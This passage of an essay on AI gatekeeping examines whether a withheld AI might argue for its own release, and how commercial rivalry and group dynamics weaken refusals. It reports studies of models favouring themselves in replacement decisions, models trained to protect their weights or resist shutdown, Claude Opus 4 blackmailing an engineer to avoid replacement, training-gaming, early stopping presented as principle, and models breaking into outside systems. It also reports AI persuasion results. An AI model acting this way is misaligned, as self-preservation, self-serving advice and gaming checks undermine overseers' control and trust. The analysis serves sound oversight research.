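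A withheld AI is more like the replacement, which is not yet in use and would gain from being installed, so the headline rates exaggerate how much bias to expect in an argument for release. But models in the replacement role still showed some bias. When the gap between the systems was small, they began to recommend themselves almost as soon as they had any advantage, while outsiders tended to keep the old system. The same bias could affect a release decision that people are still debating, since that decision is likely to be close too.

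The researchers also tested the effect of mentioning a competitor, but only on two versions of Qwen3-30B. They told the model that they would ask the competitor the same question and compare the answers. The rate rose modestly in the version without extended reasoning, from 76.6% to 81.4%. In the version with it, the rate rose from 33.2% to 38.9%, which is well within the normal variation between runs. The "competitor" was the other AI system, so the result does not show how a model reacts to news about a rival company. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old model had a larger effect, lowering the rates by 8.7 and 16.5 points.

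Safety concerns did not reliably override the bias. In one variant, the deployed system was a known security risk that produced malicious or vulnerable code more often than its replacement. The rate fell to 36.8% for gpt-oss-20b but stayed at about 78% for Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning.

These experiments differ from a real release decision. The models were playing assigned roles, and a model told that it is the deployed system may assume it should speak for that system, as a debater argues the side she has been given. Their written decisions had no consequences, and nobody tested whether the arguments would have persuaded a person. The rates don't show why the models chose as they did, but they do show that many models give different advice on identical facts when their role changes, which matters to a gatekeeper whatever the cause.

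### How training affects what a model tries to preserve

A model's apparent interests may depend on how its developer taught it to describe itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open-weight models to give different answers about what "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its weights. Others learned that they were the process currently running, the whole family of related models, a goal, or a set of preferences.

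The researchers trained each version on 1,200 short exchanges, after removing anything in them that expressed a wish or a value judgement. A typical lesson was that the model would end when its weights no longer existed anywhere, with no suggestion that this would be bad. Hao and Ho then presented proposals to end one of the five things while leaving everything else unchanged.

The models became more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. Those that identified with the running process rejected a proposal to end it 52 percentage points more often than before training. The increase was 45 points for weights, 27 for the model family, 24 for preferences and 8 for goals. In most cases the models became more willing to give up the other four, so they did not become more resistant to change in general.

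In the experiment closest to release, Hao and Ho proposed making a complete copy of the model's deployment in a place that already had all the systems it needed. The original models approved 15% of the time, and those that identified with their weights approved 53%. However, the second group also approved 29% of proposals to copy an unrelated system, up from none, so only part of the increase could reflect a preference for copying themselves. They were also more willing to be shut down if an identical copy would carry on (74% compared with 47%).

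General release creates many more running copies of a system. A model that identifies with its weights might therefore favour release for a reason unrelated to rivals or hospitals, and its developer might have given it that reason unintentionally. This is a conjecture, because Hao and Ho didn't ask any model about release and their models chose between written options. But it is another reason not to treat a model's support for its own release as an independent judgement.

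### What Claude models have asked for

The best-known case of a model pleading with decision-makers comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. The model played an assistant at a fictional company, whose emails implied that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Anthropic reported that the model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to the people who would decide.

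The researchers then designed a scenario in which Opus 4 could only accept replacement or blackmail the engineer. It often chose blackmail, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails indicated that the new system shared its values and was more capable. The pleas are more relevant here than the blackmail because they show a model appealing to the people in charge on its own behalf. But the model was trying to avoid replacement, not asking for release, and the prompt had told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

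Later Claude models have been calmer about being replaced, at least when researchers ask. In interviews that Anthropic published in April 2026, Mythos Preview said it felt positive about most aspects of its training and deployment, including its eventual replacement. The researchers also suppressed an early version's internal representations of being tested. This had only a limited effect on self-preserving behaviour, which is mild evidence that the model wasn't only acting calm for the testers.

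Mythos Preview did want a say in its own training and deployment. Another Claude model interviewed it about 50 times on each of 17 aspects of its situation, and it was consistently negative about its lack of input, though generally in mild language. In 83% of the interviews, it also worried that training had made its reports about itself unreliable. When the interviewer asked why, it nearly always replied that Anthropic had an interest in what it reported. So even the model's sincere answers may be a product of what Anthropic wanted to hear.

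Anthropic reported similar wishes from Mythos 5 in June. The model asked to be consulted about its training and deployment, but not for rights, power, persistence or control. Anthropic had consulted earlier versions of it, which most often asked for these consultations to become real and permanent. But the model's answers depended on the setting. In one conversation that resembled a therapy session, it said it didn't want Anthropic to stop running it.

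A model that wants to be consulted about deployment may not want to be released, and it might recommend caution. But a developer that regularly consults a withheld AI would give it repeated chances to argue for its own release.

No case has come to light of a model citing competition, unprompted, to argue for its own release. The models in the upgrade experiment mentioned competitive advantage only after researchers had assigned them a role and asked for a decision. Opus 4 was trying to avoid replacement, not to get released. Anthropic's summaries of its interviews with Mythos Preview don't mention it asking for general release or citing rivals. Companies publish very little of what models write to employees, so a case could exist without outsiders knowing.

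### A withheld model reviews a safety assessment

At least one company has already asked a withheld model for advice relevant to another model's release. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review a nearly final draft of the company's alignment assessment for the new model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many internal discussion channels and asked whether the draft misrepresented those discussions or left out important concerns. The company called the review an experimental source of additional assurance.

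Mythos Preview judged the draft to be "broadly accurate and candid" and found no false statements or bad-faith omissions. It had three criticisms:

- Opus 4.8 had shown a growing tendency in training to speculate about how its work would be graded. The draft concluded that this had not affected its outward behaviour, without making clear enough that no test looked specifically for *training-gaming*, in which a model behaves well because it expects training to reward it.
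- Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle, and there was reported evidence from inside the model that it knew it was taking a shortcut. The draft discussed the relevant findings in separate places and could have connected them more clearly.
- The authors needed to confirm that one claim about the late stages of training was based on a check of the version they were going to release.

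The review took no position on whether Anthropic should release Opus 4.8. Nobody had asked for one, and a report can be accurate even if the model it describes is unfit for release.

The arrangement had some of the weaknesses of any review by a related model. Both models were versions of Claude, and the experiments with real model names suggest that some models favour others from the same family. Earlier reviews also influenced later ones. When the reviewer wasn't told to avoid them, it found the review of the previous model's assessment and wrote something very similar.

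On the other hand, all three criticisms called for more caution or more checking. A reviewer that wanted to hurry the release would have had little reason to raise them, so they are modest evidence of good faith. But they were mild, and a biased reviewer might include a few mild criticisms to appear independent. Still, each one concerned something specific that Anthropic's staff could check in their own records. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming, and it could reach that conclusion without deciding whether to trust the reviewer.

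## What refusal costs a company and a lone gatekeeper

A company that refuses to release an AI gives up sales, and a competitor may pick them up. It loses those sales even if it distrusts everything the AI writes about its own release. A lone gatekeeper with no product to sell loses almost nothing by refusing.

| | Lone gatekeeper | Company |
|---|---|---|
| What a "no" costs the decider | Almost nothing | Revenue, investors' confidence, perhaps staff and influence over the field |
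| How often the decider must repeat it | Whenever the AI asks | At every review, after every rival's launch, and again for the next model |
| Who else pays | People whom the system would have helped | The same people, plus employees and shareholders |
| Whether a rival's success is visible | There may be no rival | Yes, in published scores, prices and sales |
| Who stands behind the refusal | Often nobody | Colleagues, lawyers, regulators and a written policy |

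People outside, such as the hospitals in the defence argument, lose the same amount whether a company or a lone gatekeeper refuses. A company also has losses of its own, which give it a further reason to release the AI. In the earlier example of a rival whose system would do 10 units of harm, releasing and withholding tied at 8 units each. A gatekeeper who cares only about harm would have no reason to prefer either, but a company that gives its own losses any weight would release. When displacement was lower, releasing did 11.2 units of harm and withholding did 8, so the company would release only if it counted its own losses as equal to more than 3.2 units of harm to other people.

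### What a company stands to lose

Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 put figures on some of these losses. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the company sold its shares at $83 each and, including private placements, raised more than $107 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. That valuation was roughly 43 times its revenue over the year to September, so investors were paying mostly for future growth.

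Anthropic's revenue is growing fast enough to make a short delay expensive. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reported that revenue was running at $81 billion a year on 31 October, up $10 billion in one month. If a refusal had set this growth back by a month, Anthropic would have earned about $830 million less in each following month until it caught up, or $10 billion less over a year if it never did. Withholding a single model would probably cost less than that, since other models account for part of the growth.

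A long refusal would hurt a company more than a short one. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers might keep buying older models if nobody offered better ones, but rivals usually do. Anthropic has also committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whatever happens to its sales. But it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so a delay of a few weeks would hardly threaten its survival.

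Anthropic had to disclose risks to investors in its prospectus, and some of them concern its own caution. The company warned that precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. It also disclosed that it had paused the pretraining of a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The same article reports its warning that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

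Other passages describe the risks of too little caution. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* quotes a warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee they will be right.

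Risk lists like this are weak evidence of how likely each risk is. Companies about to go public commonly list every risk they can think of, according to Jay Ritter, a University of Florida expert on listings cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But Anthropic has now told its shareholders in writing that refusal can hurt its business.

Those shareholders can't overrule a refusal by voting. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. But shareholders can sell, and a lower share price would hurt the company's employees. Khaleej Times, in *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), expected the listing to create thousands of millionaires on paper. Employees who want that money soon have a reason to hope the gatekeeper approves the release.

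Other staff leave because a company is not cautious enough. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September over the risks of AI, spent the day of the company's IPO at a protest outside its headquarters, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Nobody has published figures on whether refusals or releases drive away more people.

Lost influence is even harder to measure. According to Fudan University's summary, a 2026 report argued that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. Unlike a lone gatekeeper, a developer may have a lead to protect, and if it accepts this argument, it will see that lead as a safety measure and every lost month as a loss to the public as well. The belief may be correct, but it is also very convenient for a company with something to sell.

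### Repeated refusals and permanent releases

Suppose a company reviews a withheld system every month and has a 5% chance of agreeing to release it each time. If the reviews are independent, the chance that the company refuses all twelve times in a year is 0.95¹², or about 54%. The chance of a release is about 46% within one year and about 71% within two. For the yearly chance to be only 5%, the chance at each review would have to be about 0.4%.

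Real reviews aren't independent. A company that has refused six times is probably one of the firmer ones, so it is more likely than average to refuse a seventh time. If half of all companies would never give way and the other half had a 10% chance of giving way at each monthly review, the average chance of giving way at the first review would still be 5%, but the average chance of giving way within a year would be 36%.

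Pressure can also vary from month to month. If a company has a 2% chance of giving in each month, it has about a 22% chance of giving in within a year. If the monthly chance rises to 20% in three of those months, when a rival launches something impressive, the yearly chance rises to about 57%.

A lone gatekeeper who guarded a real AI for a year would face the same arithmetic, perhaps daily. But her situation need not change between requests, and she could stop talking to the AI, which a company whose engineers use the system every day can't easily do.

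A mistaken refusal does less harm than a mistaken release because a release is hard to undo. A company that wrongly refuses in March can correct the mistake in April, but it can't get a model's weights back once it has published them. Sam Altman gave this reason in July 2025 when he postponed an open-weight model indefinitely for more safety tests, as the Greek news site Liberal.gr reported. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models a few weeks later, in August.

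A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But by then criminals may have used it, competitors may have trained on its answers, and customers may have built products that stop working without it. Refusing to release a model can also have permanent effects, since customers who move to a rival may never return. But the developer can still reconsider a refusal. One sound review is enough to reverse a mistaken refusal, though one flawed review is also enough to release a model that should have been withheld.

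### How firms respond to news about rivals

The argument about rivals assumes that a company will change its plans when it learns what competitors are doing. Economists have tested this on ordinary businesses. *Competing in the Dark*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises one experiment for managers.

Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, added questions to a Bank of Italy survey and analysed answers from about 3,080 Italian firms. Each firm first guessed what share of similar companies used AI or robots. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the firms the actual share for their industry and size, from the previous year's survey. Finally, every firm predicted how many competitors would use these technologies by 2027 and reported its own plans.

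Most firms had guessed too low, by an average of 24.6 percentage points. Those that learned the true share raised their forecasts for competitors by 8.1 points. The proportion planning to use robots rose from 37.6% to 44.3%. Cullen and colleagues estimated that each extra percentage point of expected adoption among competitors made a firm 0.7 points more likely to plan to use them.

Plans to use AI hardly changed, rising 2.1 points for predictive AI and falling 0.2 points for generative AI. Neither change differed clearly from zero, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out effects nearly as large as the one for robots. About half of the firms already planned to use AI, which left less room for an increase. Many companies were also only experimenting with it, so a competitor's use of it may have seemed a poor guide. The Harvard institute predicted that the pressure would reach AI as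 the technology matured.

A larger experiment soon supported that prediction. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders*, surveyed 3,316 firms in twelve European Union countries and told half of them how many similar firms had invested in AI, at home and in Germany, France and Italy. The firms given this information planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next year into AI, about a fifth more than the 8.33% planned by the other firms.

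The firms responded to domestic competitors, but Baumann and colleagues found no significant effect from beliefs about firms abroad. If AI developers behaved the same way, news from another American laboratory would put more pressure on an American gatekeeper than news from China. But many European firms may compete little with companies abroad, whereas American developers regard Chinese ones as rivals.

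Both experiments measured intentions, and neither paper has been peer reviewed. The firms were also deciding whether to buy a technology, not whether to release a dangerous one. A firm that learns that its competitors use robots has some evidence that robots are profitable. A developer that learns of a competitor's launch has similar evidence that customers want such a system, but no evidence that its own system is safe.

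AI companies do change release dates because of rivals. In December 2025 OpenAI rushed out GPT-5.2 after an internal "code red" over Google's Gemini 3, released the month before, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal 'code red'*. Altman said on launch day that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's internal figures "less than feared", but OpenAI had already moved the release because of that fear.

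A developer's managers, staff and customers can see what a rival gained by releasing a model much sooner than they can see any harm the release did. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that it scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Everyone at Anthropic, and all its customers, could read that the same day.

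### Release dates and safety tests

Commercial pressure can also weaken the tests that a gatekeeper relies on. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to meet a May launch date. According to Ayag at the news site Rappler, the story came from three anonymous employees, one of whom said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the work had been stressful.

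A New York Times account from September 2026, republished by DT Next, describes something similar before the Hugging Face attack. Two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

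OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was committed to safety, took such reports seriously and had internal channels for them. He said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, while recognising "a need to move faster" on security.

The second account is better supported because the newspaper saw the messages, but its sources were anonymous and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. No one can know whether closer monitoring would have prevented the attack. Neither account concerns a system that OpenAI had decided to withhold. In both, though, the company had reportedly set the date before it had the results, so anyone with doubts had to argue for changing a plan that others were already carrying out.

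### The refusals of autumn 2026

OpenAI had already refused a release by the time that exchange became public, and Anthropic later postponed a training run. Companies can evidently refuse or delay such steps even under heavy competitive pressure.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company then used teams of AI agents to attack its own test environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure for the length of the pause.

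During those eleven days, on 28 September, the company announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model's own researchers had raised the concerns, according to Beaumont in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that a model that persists when it meets obstacles is more useful but more likely to exceed its authority. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, so OpenAI withheld an improvement that customers would have noticed.

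The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the refusal and two days before Anthropic's listing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had used the time to establish stronger safeguards.

After its listing, Anthropic announced that it would postpone the pretraining of its next model from November to January. It wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the company was moving over 100 additional employees to safety work, including some senior technical leaders. It is unclear whether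 this delay is the one already disclosed in the prospectus. Either way, Anthropic slowed down on its own, although thezvi had read the prospectus to mean that it would not.

These refusals had real drawbacks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race" where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Moving a hundred people to safety work also takes them off other work.

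There is little sign that investors or customers punished OpenAI or Anthropic for the delays. OpenAI withheld an improvement but kept selling its main product, GPT-6 Astra, throughout. In October, one source told Reuters that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion and that it expected this to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic disclosed its training pause before its listing and still sold its shares above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. The delays may still have cost both companies a lot, because nobody can observe what either would have earned without them.

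All three refusals were also short, and each left the company with something to sell. They provide little evidence about whether a developer could spend a year withholding a system far better than anything now on the market while a competitor sold one just as good. According to Mills' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back more powerful models, which may be a harder test.

### Whether public alarm made refusal cheaper

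By September 2026, a careless release had become unusually risky for a developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Days before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI revealed that its agents had visited government websites without permission. It announced the decision to shelve the model the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its authority would have been hard to justify that week.

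Some investors had begun to see misbehaviour as a commercial problem. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) that the more immediate issue was how it would affect these companies' ability to grow. A gatekeeper who heard this from shareholders could defend a refusal to release the AI as good business.

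Figures in both parties supported limits on AI, while Trump called the worries a "hoax". After the Democrats won the November midterms, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* listed a regulatory crackdown by the next Congress among investors' concerns. That gave Anthropic another reason to look careful when it announced its delay.

Alarm doesn't fully explain these decisions. OpenAI's researchers had specific evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra that might have led a company to shelve it even in a calmer month. Amodei has also given a principled reason for his decision. In an essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he argued for slowing down enough to proceed safely but rejected a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

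The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the companies refused because of what their tests found, they should refuse again whenever tests find the same thing. If they refused because the public was watching, refusing will be harder once the public loses interest, and a company that reviews a withheld system every month will eventually do so when nobody is watching.

### Why a lone gatekeeper may be weaker

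A gatekeeper may give in even with little to lose by refusing. In Yudkowsky's first two games, both gatekeepers let the AI out although they would have earned a little money by refusing, so the cost of refusing was not what persuaded them.

A company that refuses to release an AI can draw on support from other people. Its researchers can object to the release, as OpenAI's did, and its lawyers can point out that customers may sue over harm the system causes. Regulators may forbid the release, and a written policy lets an employee refuse without having to win the argument. A lone gatekeeper has no such support. If the AI argues that people are dying because they don't have its help, she must decide by herself whether to believe it, and she alone will take the blame if she is wrong.

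Requiring several people to agree can also make a mistaken release much less likely. If three people must all approve, and each independently has a 5% chance of giving way at a review, the chance that all three give way is 1 in 8,000. If any one of them can approve the release alone, the chance of a mistaken release is about 14%. The 1 in 8,000 figure is far too optimistic for colleagues who read the same forecast and own the same shares, but even partly independent reviewers can do better than one person.

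A large company can leave the decision to very few people. Employees told the New York Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of its day-to-day security decisions. An executive in that position is accountable for the launch date and the lost revenue. They may hear an objection only if someone is willing to email the company's top executives.

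## How groups weigh an argument about competition

Members of a committee deciding whether to release an AI read and hear the case for release individually, and some may discuss it with the withheld AI itself. How well AI persuades a single person therefore matters for a committee as well as for a lone gatekeeper.

### How well AI persuades one person

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with someone who argued for it, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or an AI, and the researchers did not say which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Compared with that group, the persuaders raised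 agreement by these amounts:

| Persuader | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours at the researchers' expense, and could win up to £1,000. After another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, they still trailed the AI by about four points. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. The result for opponents is more relevant to a gatekeeper who has decided to withhold a system, since she also starts out opposed.

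In the fourth study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it reply as briefly and slowly as a person. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under those limits and about 37 without them. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when someone was giving them false information. A gatekeeper who takes a week to check a written case might therefore resist much better than the participants did.

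The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of the participants again five to ten months later, 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained. But if a gatekeeper changes her mind back after five months, the system may already be in use.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the subject of release. OpenAI's o3 model and human volunteers each tried to win someone over to one of three proposals. In one of the five scenarios, the proposals concerned AI policy and affected the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knew every effect of each proposal, while the listener knew only some. The researchers designed the game so that two particular facts favoured the persuader's proposal, but all the facts together favoured a different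 one. Like the salesman in Milgrom's model, a persuader could therefore win without lying by leaving facts out.

When listeners judged the proposals by their own values, o3 won 43% of games and people won 37%, a difference that could easily be chance. When persuaders could also see the listener's answers to a few survey questions about those values, o3 won 94% and people won 54%. An AI that has read years of its gatekeepers' memos would have far more information about them than a few survey answers provide.

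These figures cover all five scenarios, and the 94% comes from only 18 games. Moore and colleagues also had to discard about two thirds of the games in that experiment, mostly because the listener's first choice didn't match the survey answers. In another experiment, the listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts and revealed its information and preferences only when asked. With this listener, o3 won 6% of games and people won 29%. o3 was therefore much better at persuading people than at working out what a listener needed to hear.

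Neither study involved a trained decision-maker with a duty to refuse. The participants risked little by changing their minds, and they had no colleagues to consult or records to check. No known experiment has tested how a real organisation responds to an AI's argument about competition. The evidence about committees comes from research on human groups and from past decisions in which no AI took part.

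### What a rival's launch does to a vote

Suppose five people review a withheld system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing to release it. If they judge independently and any one of them can release it, the chance of a mistaken release is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If at least three must agree, the chance is 0.9%, and if all five must agree, it is 0.001%.

A rival's launch breaks this independence because all five people hear about it at once. Suppose that one review in ten comes just after an impressive launch, when each member has a 55% chance of agreeing, and that the chance is 5% at the other nine. Each member's average is still 10%, but the chance of a mistaken release changes a great deal:

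| Who must agree | Independent judgements | Judgements that a rival's launch moves together |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 30% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 6% |
| All five | 0.001% | 0.5% |

If one person can release the system alone, the correlation between people's mistakes helps a little, because several mistakes tend to happen in the same review. If several people must agree, the correlation removes much of the protection. A majority is about seven times as likely to make the mistake as it would be if people's mistakes were independent, and a unanimous committee is about 500 times as likely. Just after a launch, the chance that a majority agrees to release the system is 59%.

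An appeal to sympathy is less likely to persuade the whole group at once. Suppose the AI pleads that it hates being shut away, and one member becomes 60% likely to agree while the other four remain at 5%. The chance of release would be 67% if any member could release the system alone, but 0.9% if three had to agree. A plea could sway several members if they were all fond of the system. But they might be embarrassed to repeat it in a meeting, whereas anyone can mention a competitor's launch, and colleagues can confirm the launch without trusting the AI.

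Many of those colleagues also accepted a version of the argument about competition when they took the job. Anthropic has described its existence as a calculated bet that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. Someone who joined for that reason already believes that other developers are less careful and that keeping up with them makes the world safer. She needs only one more step to conclude that the company should release its strongest model before they release theirs.

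This kind of founding purpose can also support restraint. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that a race to build AGI (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) could leave no time for safety. It promised that if a careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. An employee who took that promise seriously could point to it when a rival pulled ahead, if she thought the rival was careful.

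### Groups compete more than individuals

Psychologists have had people play the prisoner's dilemma alone or in groups, and groups usually compete more often than individuals do. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons in *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003) and attributed the difference to greater fear and greed between groups. Fear means expecting the other side to compete, and greed means wanting to profit if it cooperates.

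The difference was larger when the members of a group made one joint decision, when participants could communicate freely, and when the conflict of interest was severe. All three conditions are common when a company decides whether to release a system. The difference was smaller when the opponent matched each choice. Developers that reliably matched each other's caution would therefore put less pressure on each other's committees.

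Much of this research used American students, but *Discontinuity Effect in Japan* reports a similar result from 160 Japanese students who played ten rounds. An experiment in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* separated the effect of being in a group from the effect of facing one. Players competed most when both sides were groups, as rival companies are.

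A more recent experiment, Wildschut and Insko's *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (2025), had 398 British students make a single choice, either for themselves or as a member of a group that they were told would decide by majority vote. Group members chose to compete 74% of the time and individuals 63%. When both sides had equal power, group members competed 69% of the time and individuals 43%. When power was unequal, the stronger side competed 80% of the time and the weaker side 65%. A lead may therefore not make a developer generous.

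The group members distrusted the other side more and cared more about out-earning it, and that wish best matched the pattern of competitive choices. They never discussed their decision, so the result can't be due to one forceful member persuading the others. The result comes from a single choice by students, most of them young women, playing for small rewards.

One explanation Wildschut and Insko list is that group members can justify selfish behaviour as concern for their own side. An employee can tell herself that she favours a release for her colleagues' sake. In a company founded to make AI safer, she can also tell herself it is for everyone's sake, because the company's success is supposed to benefit the public. That may be true, but the student groups were already more competitive without a public benefit to justify it.

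People may also compete because they expect to answer to their colleagues. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) tested this with 236 female students. Some played for themselves, and others played in three-person teams that would share their winnings. Half of the students expected to meet the people on their side of the room afterwards to discuss their choices. Among these, team members competed 50% of the time and individual players 14%. Among the other half, whose choices were private, the figures were 26% and 17%, a difference that could be due to chance.

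Team members who expected the meeting were more likely than individual players to believe that the others on their side wanted them to compete. An executive who believes her colleagues want a launch may feel similar pressure, even if each of them privately has doubts.

Merely thinking of themselves as part of a group can make people more competitive. In *Social categorization and group-motivated interindividual-intergroup discontinuity*, Böhm, Rothermund and Kirchkamp found that players competed more when the researchers made their membership of an arbitrary group noticeable. AI company staff have much more in common than an arbitrary label, including a mission and often a financial stake in the company.

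Rivalry can also bring the members of a group closer together. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports an experiment in which players contributed far more to their own group when it was competing with another. This effect can help a company get work done, but a sceptic who delays a release during a race may seem to be letting the team down.

### Discussion and the facts that everyone knows

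When a committee discusses a decision before voting, the discussion tends to push it further in the direction that most members already favoured, an effect psychologists call *group polarisation*. For example, *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Gong, Baron and Kunreuther) describes an experiment by Shupp and Williams in which individuals and three-person groups valued lottery tickets. Individuals were more cautious about tickets that would probably lose than about tickets that would probably win. Groups were even more cautious than individuals about the probable losers, and less cautious about the probable winners.

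Political views can shift in the same way. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered small groups from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one. After the groups discussed a climate treaty, average support for it among people from Colorado Springs fell from about 5 to about 3 on a ten-point scale, while support in Boulder rose slightly from an already high level. Members of each group mostly heard arguments for the view they already held and learned that others shared it.

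If most members of a release committee joined the company because they believed that careful developers must stay ahead, discussing a rival's launch should strengthen that belief. But polarisation can also work against release. A committee made up of the employees in Mills' report who doubt that the strongest models can be released safely would probably become more opposed to release after a discussion. The result depends partly on what the people invited already think.

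Groups also spend too much time discussing what all their members already know. In a 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked four-person groups of students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the candidate with the most good points. In other groups, each member saw only some of that candidate's good points. Those groups could still have pooled all the information by talking, but only 18% chose him.

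In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind. Groups that had to pool scattered facts were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the facts from the start.

Everyone at an AI company knows what a competitor released last week, but perhaps only one security engineer knows that the company's own model ignored a limit during a test. A committee that follows the pattern in these experiments will discuss the competitor at length and may never hear about the test. It will also discuss the company's founding purpose, which every member knows. But the specific reason to make an exception may be known to only one person, who might not realise that the others have never heard it.

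### The Challenger teleconference

The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on its last flight, in January 1986, is a well-documented case of a group reversing a refusal. On the evening of 27 January, the night before the launch, Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA. Its engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. They advised against launching until the joints were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. The forecast for the morning was below freezing.

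One NASA manager said he was appalled by the recommendation, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk among themselves. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to support launching, and the engineers had no vote. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

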